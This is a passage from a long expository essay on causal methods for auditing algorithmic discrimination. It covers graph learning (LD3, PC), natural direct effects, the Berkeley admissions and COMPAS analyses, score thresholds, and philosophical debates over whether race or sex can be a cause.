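| Rule 1 | no | no | no |
| Rule 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rule 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Crossed rule | yes | no | no |

LD3 gets Rule 3 right because it first finds that qualification is a parent and then compares equally qualified applicants rather than overall acceptance rates. The crossed rule accepts qualified applicants from group 0 and unqualified applicants from group 1. The two groups are equally qualified, so qualification is independent of group and LD3 leaves it out of the final test, which then compares two acceptance rates of 50%.

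### Recidivism scores and liver transplants

Maasch and colleagues first compared LD3 with other methods on data simulated from a model of grape production in Tuscany. With 1,000 records, LD3 found 95% of the true parents and PC found 21%. With 250 records, LD3 found only 55%, and two other methods found more, but every parent LD3 reported was correct.

They then applied LD3, PC and another local method, LDECC, to the COMPAS records. All three methods found an arrow from race to the risk score at each of three significance thresholds. Only LD3 found that juvenile offences were a parent of the score, and it did so at every threshold. This finding agrees with the developer's description of the tool.

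This is fairly good evidence that the recorded variables do not explain the whole connection between race and the score, but much weaker evidence that COMPAS uses race. The developer lists criminal history and juvenile delinquency "among other factors", and any of these factors missing from the file could produce the arrow. Maasch and colleagues give the same warning.

They also looked for an arrow from race to actual reoffending within two years. LD3 found none at a threshold of 0.005 but found one at 0.01 and 0.05. The estimated average direct effect was indistinguishable from zero in all three runs, so the arrow may be a false positive. Alternatively, race could be associated with reoffending in opposite directions in different subgroups, which an average would hide.

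The second application concerned sex and liver transplants in the United States. The records covered 21,101 patients from 2017 to 2019 and 22,807 from 2020 to 2022. In both periods, LD3 found an arrow from sex to receiving a liver. It also identified the main criteria of the allocation policy, including a disease severity score, as parents of receiving a liver. PC and LDECC also found the arrow from sex but usually missed several of these criteria. PC drew arrows from weight and height to sex, and LDECC identified variables recorded earlier as effects of receiving a liver.

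These impossible arrows make LD3 look better, but the comparison somewhat favours LD3 because it assumes that the outcome comes last, whereas PC evidently ran without any such restriction. The order that Cohausz and colleagues recommend would have ruled out an arrow from weight to sex.

| Data | Method | Tests, relative to LD3 | Running time, relative to LD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | PC and LDECC | at least 11.7 times | 46 times on average |
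| Liver transplants | PC | 479 to 1,021 times | 2,295 to 5,870 times |
| Liver transplants | LDECC | 42 to 984 times | 197 to 5,774 times |

On the liver data, LD3 took about a tenth of a second and PC took four to nine minutes. A few minutes wouldn't hold up an audit, so the number of tests probably matters more for accuracy than for speed. PC ran at least 35,000 tests on each set of liver records. With that many tests, even a significance threshold of 1% could produce hundreds of false alarms, and each error can affect which tests PC runs next.

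### How a small sample deletes a real arrow

An independence test calculates how often chance alone would produce a dependence at least as strong as the one in the records. If that probability is below a threshold, often 5%, the graph-learning algorithm treats the variables as dependent. Otherwise it treats them as independent, even if the sample was too small to reveal a dependence. A missing arrow in a learned graph may therefore mean only that the algorithm found too little evidence for it.

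Suppose a file contains 1,000 qualified applicants, half from each group. They fall into 25 equally common profiles according to their work history, with 20 people from each group in every profile. In 24 profiles, the program accepts half of everyone. In the other, which covers people returning from a long career break, it accepts 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. The program clearly uses group, but the overall acceptance rates are 50.8% and 49.2%. With a threshold of 5%, standard tests would detect the difference about this often:

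| Comparison of the two groups | Chance of detecting a difference |
|---|---|
| All qualified applicants together | 8% |
| Within each profile, adding up the evidence from all 25 | 22% |
| Only people returning from a career break | 70% |

Comparing all the applicants together is almost useless, since this test would report a difference 5% of the time even if the program ignored group. PC and LD3 would both still rely on it. PC runs the simplest test first and deletes a line as soon as one test finds independence. LD3 leaves work history out of its final test because work history is independent of group.

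Adding up the evidence from all 25 profiles works better, but the 24 unaffected profiles contribute mostly noise, so this test would need about 3,600 qualified applicants to detect the difference 80% of the time. Testing only people returning from a career break works well with the existing file, but the investigator has to suspect that profile in advance. Someone who tested all 25 separately would expect about one false alarm, and the usual correction for this lowers the significance threshold to 0.2%. The affected profile would then typically not be significant, since a typical result is 14 of 20 accepted from group 0 and 6 of 20 from group 1.

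Real datasets can be even smaller. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, used records of 299 heart failure patients to compare the graphs learned by four algorithms with one drawn with the help of a medical expert. Of the 27 connections in the expert's graph, PC found 7 and added 4 others. LiNGAM, the most successful algorithm, found 10. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9 percentage points with the expert's graph and +3.2 with a learned one, although neither clearly differed from zero. Some of the mismatch between the graphs may come from the benchmark, which relied on a single expert and contained loops, which a DAG can't represent.

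### How an unrecorded input creates a false arrow

A larger sample doesn't help if the file omits something the decision depends on. Cohausz and colleagues describe students who take two courses. Motivation affects the results of both, but only the teacher of the first course discriminates by gender. Suppose half the men and half the women are motivated. The first teacher passes all the motivated men, half the motivated women and nobody else. The second teacher passes exactly the motivated students.

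| Result in the first course | Men who pass the second course | Women who pass the second course |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 100% | 100% |
| Failed | 0% | 33% |
| All students | 50% | 50% |

Some women failed the first course only because the first teacher discriminated against them. If the file omits motivation, the second teacher therefore seems to favour women among students who failed that course. LD3 would treat the first result as a parent of the second, compare students with the same first result, and report an arrow from gender to the second teacher's decision. LD3 assumes that the file includes every parent, which is false here.

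Rule 3 and the second teacher produce the same pattern of independences. The groups have equal rates overall but unequal rates once we condition on the other recorded variable. PC would delete the line between the protected attribute and the decision in both cases, which is wrong for Rule 3. LD3 would report an arrow in both, which is wrong for the second teacher. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would have to measure motivation or find out how the second teacher decides.

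## Evidence from recorded decisions: measuring direct influence

An independence test can suggest that a decision depends directly on a protected attribute, but it does not measure how much difference the attribute makes. To estimate that, analysts usually assume a graph instead of searching for one. They decide which variables could lie between the attribute and the decision, then calculate how much influence remains along the arrow A → Ŷ.

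### The natural direct effect

Suppose again that group affects qualification, so that A can influence the output both directly and through X. Judea Pearl's natural direct effect separates these influences by imagining a mixed situation. The employer's rule treats every applicant as a member of group 1, but applicants keep the qualifications they would have had in group 0. We compare this with a situation in which everyone belongs to group 0 in both respects:

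NDE = P(Ŷ_{A←1, X←X₀} = 1) − P(Ŷ_{A←0} = 1).

Here X₀ is the qualification an applicant would have had as a member of group 0. The effect is "natural" because each applicant's X takes the value it would have had in group 0, not one value the analyst chooses for everyone.

Nobody can observe the mixed situation. But if no unrecorded factor affects two or more of A, X and Ŷ, and both groups include qualified and unqualified people, we can calculate the effect from the records:

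NDE = Σ [P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, X = x) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, X = x)] × P(X = x | A = 0).

The bracket compares equally qualified people from the two groups. The last factor weights each comparison by how common that level of qualification is in group 0, where 60% are qualified.

Rule 2 accepts everyone in group 0 and only the qualified members of group 1. Moving from group 0 to group 1 makes no difference to qualified people, but it lowers an unqualified person's probability of acceptance from 1 to 0. The direct effect is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4. Rule 3 accepts every qualified member of group 1 and half the qualified members of group 0, so its direct effect is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = +0.3.

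The natural indirect effect instead fixes the group that the rule responds to and changes only the qualifications. All three rules accept exactly the qualified members of group 1, so with the group fixed at 1, reducing the share of qualified applicants from 60% to 30% lowers the acceptance rate by 0.3.

| Rule | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
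| Rule 2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Rule 3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The effects depend on the order of the changes. If we lower the qualifications while Rule 2 still treats everyone as group 0, the indirect effect is zero, because the rule accepts everyone in group 0. The effects also depend on the direction of the change. Rule 2 has a direct effect of +0.7 when we move from group 1 to group 0, because 70% of group 1 are unqualified and would be accepted if the rule treated them as group 0. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, suggest reversing the sign of the effect in one direction and averaging it with the effect in the other, which gives −0.55 for Rule 2 and +0.225 for Rule 3. This treats the groups symmetrically, but the average no longer describes what would happen to either group.

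### Berkeley's admissions

The best-known real example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44% of its 8,442 male applicants and about 35% of its 4,321 female applicants. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues analysed the records in 1975 and found that the gap arose because women tended to apply to more competitive departments. Once they accounted for department, they found a small bias in favour of women.

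Textbooks usually print the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Male applicants | Men admitted | Female applicants | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| 2 | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| 3 | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| 4 | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| 5 | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| 6 | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

Plečko and Bareinboim give the gap as 14 percentage points, which matches these six departments and not the whole university.

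We can apply the formula with sex as A and department as X. If each department had admitted women at the rate it admitted men, 30.2% of the women would have got in instead of 30.4%. The direct effect of moving from female to male is therefore close to zero, and almost the whole gap comes from where women applied. In the other direction, if each department had admitted men at the rate it admitted women, 51.6% of the men would have got in instead of 44.5%, a direct effect of about 7 percentage points in favour of women. This effect comes mainly from Department 1, which admitted women at a higher rate than men and received far more applications from men.

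Pearl reads the dispute as one about a direct effect. Department is a mediator, a variable on a path from sex to admission, and comparing men and women within departments blocks that path. This is the right comparison for judging whether the departments treated women differently. It would not measure the total influence of sex, which includes whatever led women to apply to different departments than men.

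Even for the direct effect, the comparison works only if nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of department and admission. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection with Bickel, and Pearl agrees with it. An invented university shows how much an unrecorded factor can matter. Half its applicants of each sex are strong at mathematics, and all of these apply to engineering, as do half the weaker men. The other weaker men and all the weaker women apply to history. Engineering admits 90% of strong men, 70% of strong women and 30% of weaker applicants. History admits 30% of applicants of either sex.

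| Applicants | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, all | 70% | 70% |
| Engineering, strong at mathematics | 90% | 70% |
| Engineering, weaker at mathematics | 30% | none applied |
| History | 30% | 30% |
| Both departments | 60% | 50% |

An analyst without the mathematics scores sees equal admission rates for men and women in each department, so the formula gives a direct effect of zero and attributes the whole 10-point gap to choice of department. With the scores, the whole gap is a direct effect and none of it comes from choice of department. If engineering treated women as it treats men, the women's admission rate would rise from 50% to 60%. Sending half the weaker women to engineering would not change the rate, because both departments admit 30% of weaker applicants.

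The mistake arises because sex and mathematical strength both affect department, making it a collider. Looking only within engineering therefore compares women, all of whom are strong, with men, a third of whom are weaker. The total of 10 points is correct in both analyses. Plečko and Bareinboim point out more generally that when a hidden factor affects both the mediator and the output, analysts may still be able to calculate the total influence but not how it divides into direct and indirect parts.

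### A standard graph

Drawing a complete graph of a real dataset requires many judgements. Plečko and Bareinboim reduce the number with a template that they call the standard fairness model. The analyst only has to sort the variables into four sets:

- the protected attribute;
- the output;
- mediators, which the attribute may affect;
- confounders, which the attribute does not affect but which may be associated with it through some unrecorded history.

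In their COMPAS graph, the confounders are age and sex, and the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. The analyst doesn't need to know whether juvenile offences affect the degree of the charge, because arrows within a set don't affect the estimates. But the model assumes that no other hidden common cause connects the sets, an assumption that fails at the invented university.

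Arrows have a weaker meaning in these diagrams than in a minimal graph. An arrow means only that one variable may directly affect another, while a missing arrow means that it does not. The standard model can therefore include A → Ŷ for every dataset. Whether A directly influences the output is a structural question in Plečko and Bareinboim's terms, and the answer depends on whether the mechanism that produces Ŷ takes A as an argument.

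To test for direct influence using recorded decisions, analysts need a measure they can estimate. Plečko and Bareinboim call a measure admissible if it is zero whenever the mechanism does not take A as an argument. The gap in acceptance rates is not admissible for this purpose, since Rule 1 produces a gap of 30 points without using group. Total influence is inadmissible for the same reason. The natural direct effect is admissible, because changing only the value of A that a rule receives can't alter the output if the rule ignores A. If the estimated direct effect is clearly different from zero and the assumptions hold, the graph needs an arrow from A to the output.

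With confounders z and mediators w, they recommend measuring the effect among members of one group. For members of group 0 moving to group 1, the formula is

Σ [P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, z, w) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, z, w)] × P(z, w | A = 0).

This version has a useful property. Confounders and mediators enter it in the same way, so moving a variable from one set to the other leaves the result unchanged. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code among possible confounders, but housing discrimination would make it a mediator. An analyst who is unsure gets the same direct effect either way, and only the division of the remaining gap changes. (The symmetric average loses this property, because it also uses the mediators that people would have had in the other group.)

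Omitting a variable can distort the result much more. The program discussed earlier accepts qualified applicants who live within an hour of the office, as 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 do. The direct effect is zero if the file includes the address but 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.24 if it doesn't, although the program is the same. In real data on heart failure patients, Nagesh and colleagues found that replacing the expert's graph with a learned one reversed the sign of the estimated direct effect.

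### Zero on average

An admissible measure has to be zero when there is no arrow, but it can also be zero when there is one. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a start-up that takes gender into account in opposite ways at different ages. Among younger applicants, being male raises the chance of being hired by 20 percentage points. Among older applicants, it lowers the chance by 20 points. Half the applicants are older, so the natural direct effect is

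0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0,

although gender affects everybody's chances. The crossed rule, under which changing any applicant's group reverses the decision, also has a direct effect of zero when half the applicants are qualified.

Averaging over a narrower group can reveal the influence. Women at the start-up tend to be younger than the men, so the direct effect among female applicants alone is 3.6 points. Among younger applicants it is the full 20 points. Plečko and Bareinboim call one measure more powerful than another if the second is zero whenever the first is. The most powerful measure would be the effect on each individual, but, as with counterfactual fairness, we can't determine it from records.

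Under the standard model, the finest comparison the records allow is between people who share every recorded confounder and mediator. This comparison also determines whether a minimal graph needs the arrow A → Ŷ, so an auditor checking for the arrow should look at these differences before averaging them. The average is still useful for measuring overall harm to a group, and it is more stable when few people share the same characteristics.

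Averaging over a narrower group sometimes makes an employer look better. In another example, a company favours men by 10 points, except among very highly educated applicants, where it treats men and women alike. The average direct effect is 9.2 points. The company could truthfully tell a court that it does not discriminate among the highly educated people it most wants to hire, but this would be a poor defence against a complaint from any other applicant.

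### Estimates for COMPAS and for pay

Plečko and Bareinboim connect these measures with two doctrines of American discrimination law. They match the direct effect with disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. They match the remaining effects with disparate impact, which covers neutral practices that harm one group more than another. The law may still permit some of these effects for business necessity, as when a university considers which department someone applied to.

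In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) compare the influence of race on COMPAS, Northpointe's risk score, with the influence of race on actual reoffending within two years. They start from a gap of 9 percentage points between the shares of non-white and white defendants classified as high-risk.

| Part of the difference between the races | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's score |
|---|---|---|
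| Direct | not distinguishable from zero | clearly different from zero |
| Through criminal record and charge | present | smaller than for reoffending |
| Associated with age and sex | present | not distinguishable from that for reoffending |

The direct effect on the score agrees with the arrow that Maasch and colleagues found, but an input missing from the records could produce either one. If that input were a good predictor of reoffending, we would expect race to have a direct effect on reoffending too. There is no clear effect of this kind, which makes it harder to defend this part of the racial difference in scores as accurate prediction, whatever its source. This is only moderate evidence, because a real effect may be too small to detect and the records include only the reoffending that the authorities know about.

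Plečko's online *COMPAS Analysis* notes that the arrow from race to prior offences may represent bias in policing or the courts. That bias would count as part of the indirect effect, so a small direct effect would not show that the justice system had treated the groups equally.

Plečko and Bareinboim also tested three methods for closing the overall gap on the COMPAS data. One reweights the training records, another constrains the training, and the third adjusts the finished predictions. All three made the gap much smaller but did not reliably remove the direct, indirect and confounded parts. A theorem about linear models helps explain why. If we draw a model's coefficients at random, the most accurate linear predictor with no overall gap almost never has all three parts equal to zero. Training for equal averages therefore tends to produce influences that offset each other, as in Rule 3.

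The paper's clearest estimate of the size of direct influence comes from 2018 census data on US government employees, among whom men earned $14,000 a year more than women. It puts the direct effect of gender at $9,980, give or take $1,049, after allowing for age, race, nationality, family status, education and information about work. This figure would include the effect of any relevant job differences missing from the data. Under the paper's own formula, the published parts of the pay gap add up to about $16,800 rather than $14,000. Reversing the sign of the confounded part would give about $13,400, so the paper may contain a sign error, though this would not affect the direct estimate.

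### From scores to decisions

Many algorithms produce a score, and an organisation then accepts everyone above a threshold. An auditor who finds no average influence on the score can't assume there is none on the decision.

Plečko and Bareinboim give an example involving indirect influence. Women's school test scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and men's between 1 and 2. Women who score above 0.5 receive extra encouragement and score 2 points higher on a later admission test, while everyone else repeats their earlier score. Both sexes therefore average 1.5 on the admission test. A university predicts each applicant's future grades from this test alone, so gender has no average influence on the prediction. The university then admits everyone who scored above 1.75, which is half the women and a quarter of the men.

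In the same way, a direct influence that averages to zero in the score can reappear in the decision. Suppose half the applicants in each group would score 0.45 and half 0.65 if the program ignored group. For members of group 1, the program raises the low scores and lowers the high scores by 0.1. Everyone in group 1 then scores 0.55, and the average direct effect on the score is zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the employer accepts half of group 0 and all of group 1, so the average direct effect on the decision is +0.5.

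Thresholding does not add a new arrow in this example, since the score already used group. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that if a score does not depend on A for any individual, applying the same threshold to everyone can't make the decision depend on A. If the influence of A on the score is zero only on average, their guarantee covers linear transformations of the score, but a threshold isn't linear.

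Thresholds can also greatly enlarge a small influence. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. It trains a program on these decisions, and the program gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the company hires all the men and none of the women, so the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100. A threshold of 0.4 would remove the gap by accepting everyone.

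To measure what the threshold adds, they split the decision into the score S and a remainder, M = Ŷ − S, which they call the margin complement. A man with a score of 0.51 whom the company hires has a remainder of 0.49. Since Ŷ = S + M for every person,

direct effect on Ŷ = direct effect on S + direct effect on M.

The indirect and confounded effects can be divided in the same way as the direct effect. In the COMPAS data, a threshold of 50% contributed markedly to all three. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that regulators who allow an influence on a score for reasons of business necessity should also say whether the threshold is allowed to enlarge that influence.

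They applied the same method to intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. A program predicted which patients would die in hospital or stay in intensive care for more than ten days, and selected the half at highest risk for closer monitoring. The direct effect of race reduced black patients' chance of selection compared with white patients, and the threshold added to this effect. The indirect and confounded effects worked in the opposite direction, through measures such as the admission diagnosis, age and chronic illness. The threshold's contribution to the direct effect was large for only a small minority of patients, which makes sense because a small change in a patient's score alters the decision only if the score is close to the threshold.

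## Can race or sex be a point in a causal graph?

The direct effects in the last section are comparisons between people who differ in race or sex but have the same other features. These comparisons make sense only if race and sex are variables distinct from those features. Critics doubt that they are, because nobody can set a person's race or sex, and because some of the features may be part of what race and sex are.

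### No causation without manipulation

The statistician Paul Holland stated the first objection as a slogan in 1986: "no causation without manipulation". He counted something as a cause only if it could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) finds a similar view in a 1979 text on experimental design by Cook and Campbell. If Holland is right, P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1)) has no meaning when A is a person's race. Total influence, the natural direct effect and counterfactual fairness all rely on such quantities, so they would have no meaning either.

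The practical difficulty of changing something is alone a poor reason to deny that it is a cause. Judea Pearl gives the example of the moon, which nobody can move but whose gravity causes the tides. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, adds that an ethics board would forbid an experiment that made people smoke, yet we know what such an experiment would involve.

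Weinberger thinks the real difficulty is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties. A drug trial works because the treated and untreated patients differ, on average, only in their treatment. If changing a person's race would change everything else about them, we could not tell whether race caused an outcome or was merely evidence of it.

A change we can imagine may also be the wrong one for the question being asked. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi described an imaginary experiment that alters a fetus's genes to change the future child's race. But a candidate who was turned down for a job last week isn't asking what would have happened if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race, since in that life she might never have applied.

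### Perceptions, components and signals

Researchers have suggested three things to study in place of race itself. One is the decision-maker's perception of race, which Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 as the thing to manipulate in experiments on discrimination. Such an experiment tests how an employer would respond to perceiving an applicant as black or as white, so nobody has to change the applicant's race. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of this perception may be the internal direction that Karvonen and Marks used to reduce the gap between colleges.

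Weinberger objects that perceived race can't replace race everywhere in a graph. If X in A → X → Ŷ is an applicant's earlier schooling, the employer's perception of the applicant did not affect it, so the arrow into X must start from some other variable. He also considers an employer who rejects a white candidate after mistaking them for black. On one view, which he admits is controversial, this is not racial discrimination, because discrimination requires an accurate perception. Eidelson's account requires only a perceived difference, so it counts the rejection as racial discrimination.

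Sen and Wasow (2016) instead describe race as a "bundle of sticks", with components such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood. A researcher can change one component without changing the others. Weinberger finds this account incomplete because it lacks a criterion for what counts as a component of race. It also doesn't explain why an auditor replaces a name with one typical of another race, when any different name would change that component too.

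*Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) takes the idea further by leaving the social category out of the graph and including at most one of the features that make it up. This avoids interventions that make no sense, but it can distort the estimates for the remaining arrows. If a program reads both neighbourhood and dialect but the graph includes only neighbourhood, the estimated influence of neighbourhood may include some of dialect's.

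Weinberger's proposal treats a name as a signal of race. The auditor sets the signal to the value it would probably have had if the applicant had been of another race, while the applicant's race stays the same. Similarly, to test whether authenticity affects a painting's price, we would tell buyers that a genuine painting was a forgery, since nobody can turn a genuine painting into a forgery. People must recognise the signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American names, because people in their survey did not perceive them that way.

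Researchers can also block a signal. A study of traffic stops compared racial disparities by day and by night, on the assumption that police can't see a driver's race in the dark. A larger disparity by day would be evidence that the police were using race.

The method works less well when the signals are hard to list. After a 2016 presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, academics staged a play in which a man copied Clinton's words and gestures and a woman copied Trump's. Many in the audience liked the man playing Clinton less than Clinton herself, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This might mean that Clinton had not suffered from bias, or that people read the same smile differently in a man. A better test would adjust the gestures too, but it is unclear what else it should adjust. Weinberger concludes that when the list of signals is open-ended, a claim about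 the effect of gender has no clear causal meaning. Résumés avoid most of this problem because they contain few signals, though he accepts that his method can't separate race from class.

### The constructivist objection

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2018) that the problem lies in what researchers take race to be, not in whether it can be manipulated. People can sometimes get around the practical limits on manipulation, as the comedian Eddie Murphy did when he passed as white in a television sketch.

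Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply this objection to causal graphs. They start from modularity, the assumption that we can change one mechanism in a graph without changing the others. Pearl's graph of the Berkeley admissions corresponds to two equations:

D = f(S),

Ŷ = g(S, D),

where S is sex, D is choice of department and Ŷ is the admission decision. We can separate direct from indirect influence only if f can change while g stays the same. This assumes that sex is distinct from choice of department. It also assumes that sex would mean the same thing to an admissions committee if men and women chose the same departments.

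Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories don't work like this. They use Catholicism as an example because most people accept that a religion consists of beliefs and practices. An arrow from "Catholic" to belief in the Pope's infallibility seems wrong, and so does an arrow in the other direction. A cause comes before its effect, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. But the doctrine is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, just as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule. Philosophers call this relation constitution.

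Treating constitution as causation has strange results. Suppose we intervene to make all Catholics attend a Saturday service at a synagogue instead of Sunday Mass. In a modular graph, "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the category itself would change.

They say the same about sex. They write that "math is a male-y thing," meaning that more men than women apply to study it and that people associate it with men. If that is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society, the arrow from sex to department represents part of the category of sex as an effect of sex.

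Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with attached earlobes to show that the categories must be social. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes may be irrational or unkind, but discrimination law does not address that kind of wrong. It would be the kind the law addresses if society began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and towards the humanities. They infer that the social patterns that make sex discrimination wrong are part of what sex is as a social category.

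This inference seems weaker than the Catholic example. Whether an act is wrong can depend on circumstances that are not part of the thing acted on. Lighting a bonfire may be wrong because of a drought, but the drought is not part of the bonfire. Someone could agree that the history of how women have been treated explains why sex discrimination is wrong and still define sex by physical traits.

If their account of the categories is right, though, we can't use the distinction between direct and indirect influence to separate acting on sex from acting on something else. They recommend drawing constitutive diagrams, which show what makes up a category, and then arguing about which ways of acting on that category are unfair.

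### What constitution does to the formal conditions

An invented example shows the effect on the Markov condition and minimality. A town regards people as gentry if they have at least two of three things: land, a title and a degree from the old college. Half the residents have each of these, and the three are independent. Three quarters of landowners are therefore gentry, compared with one quarter of everyone else. Land and status are strongly dependent because owning land is part of being gentry. Neither causes the other, and they have no common cause.

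A graph that has no arrow between land and status violates the Markov condition. We can restore the condition by drawing arrows to status from land, title and degree, since they determine it. But the new graph implies that we could intervene to make someone with none of the three a member of the gentry. That is impossible by definition, so the arrows represent the probabilities correctly but lack their usual causal meaning.

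Suppose an employer accepts all the gentry and nobody else. The result is then independent of land, title and degree given status, and independent of status given those three. We can delete the arrow from status to the result or the arrows from the other three, but not all of them, so two minimal graphs fit the records. Two minimal graphs also fit the records in the country that drafted all men and no women, but there an auditor could distinguish between them by inventing an application from a woman who had served. No such application could distinguish an employer who favours the gentry from one who favours people with two of the three, because nobody can be gentry without land, title or degree.

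A second employer accepts all landowners and nobody else. One applicant has land and a title but no degree, and would stop being gentry if they lost either the land or the title. The employer would still accept them without the title but would reject them without the land, so the question "What would happen if this person weren't gentry?" has no single answer.

The philosopher Alexander Tolbert thinks that race has versions of both problems and that we should withhold judgement on whether it is a cause. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses his arguments. One is that race and economic status can be so closely connected that full support fails, leaving nobody from one group to compare with people in the other. The other is that race is ambiguous. The standard example of an ambiguous variable is total cholesterol, which combines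 a kind that raises the risk of heart disease with a kind that lowers it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind we raise.

Race may be ambiguous in this way because it groups people with different histories. American statistics count both recent Nigerian immigrants and descendants of people enslaved in the United States as black, although the two groups often differ in education and family wealth. Variables for ancestry, immigration history and wealth might have more stable effects on income. But a researcher who used them would learn the effects of those variables, and would still have to explain how they combine into an effect of race.

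One reply to the first argument is that wealth is an effect of race, so a researcher estimating total influence shouldn't hold it fixed. Tolbert answers that differences in wealth also help create and maintain racial categories, so the graph would need arrows in both directions between race and wealth, which a DAG can't contain. Giving the variables dates would remove the loop. A group's poverty in one generation can affect how society classifies its children, and that classification can affect the children's wealth later. But adding dates doesn't help if wealth is part of race at a single moment.

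### Two graphs instead of one

Mossé and colleagues accept that race may be partly made up of social features, but argue that it can still be a cause. They compare race to colour. A bird that pecks at red objects pecks at a crimson one, and we can say it did so because the object was red or because it was crimson. Colour and shade can't be separate causes in one graph, because nobody can change an object from red to blue and leave it crimson. But we can put them in two graphs, one more detailed than the other, and state which shades count as which colour.

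In the same way, race can go in one graph and its constituents in another. The two graphs are consistent if every change in the constituents that changes a person's race in a given way has the same effect on the outcome. Mossé and colleagues call this causal consistency, and they allow it to hold approximately. The employer who accepts only gentry satisfies it, since any change that costs an applicant their status also costs them the job, but the employer who accepts landowners doesn't. In a résumé audit, changing "Greg" to "Jamal" may have a different effect from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", the name of a historically black university. Whether race is a useful cause to include therefore depends largely on the results of experiments.

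We can't determine by experiment which features should change along with the protected attribute. In the Supreme Court case *Bostock*, an employer had fired a gay man because of his sexual orientation. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Mossé and colleagues consider the choice between such comparisons partly moral.

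They also answer the worry that being hired or rejected is itself part of a person's race. The decision under audit has not happened yet, so it can't already be part of the applicant's race. This argument supports the arrow A → Ŷ better than the arrows between A and X, because the output comes after whatever makes up A.

The objection is also weaker when applied to one person than to a whole society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that a researcher can easily tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and observe the decision. They deny that this isolates the effect of Catholicism as a social category, since the Pope remains part of Catholicism whatever one candidate believes. Their point matters most for predictions about a changed society. Suppose a committee admits 60% of the men who apply for mathematics and 50% of equally strong women, because it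 thinks of mathematics as a subject for men. If as many women as men applied for years, the committee might lose this prejudice, and g would change along with f. A trained program would keep the same g until somebody retrained it.

### The same record read differently

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, extend the objection to perceived race. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to file charges. Researchers usually define the effect of perceived race as

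E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)],

where E means the average, Y is the charging decision, D is the race the prosecutor perceives (b for black, w for white) and X is the rest of the file. X is supposed to be the same in both cases. But suppose the file says that the arrest took place in Brownsville, a poor and largely black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. A prosecutor may find this location unremarkable for a black person and surprising for a white person. The words in the file are the same, but what the prosecutor takes from them is different.

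Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite psychological research with a similar result, in which people were more likely to call a push violent if the person pushing was black. They therefore replace X in the formula with the record considered as a black person's or a white person's.

The change affects how Hu and Kohler-Hausmann interpret a study by Gaebler and colleagues, which found that prosecutors charged black and white people with similar files at similar rates. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this conclusion also requires the moral assumption that prosecutors should treat identical files alike. Someone might think prosecutors should give less weight to a black person's earlier arrests, because discriminatory policing makes black people more likely to be arrested. On that view, equal charging rates would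 not show equal treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't reject tests of discrimination, but they want researchers to state and defend such assumptions.

An ordinary causal graph can represent a prosecutor who reads the same record differently for different races, because P(Ŷ | A, X) can depend on X differently for each value of A. Statisticians call this an interaction. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dislike the term because it suggests that race and the record have separate meanings before they combine. Their objection doesn't seem to matter for detecting an arrow. If changing only the stated race in a file changes the decision, the stated race affected the decision, however it changed the prosecutor's reading of the rest of the file.

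### Which effect of race?

Both sides usually assume that an effect of race has to hold everything else equal. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, drops this assumption. He defines the effect of race on a decision-maker as

y(1, v) − y(0, v′),

where y is the decision, the first entry is the race in the file, and v and v′ are the other features. They may be the same or different. The "all-else-equal" effect gives both races the same distribution of features, while the "within-race" effect gives each race its own. Researchers can also keep some features equal and let others vary.

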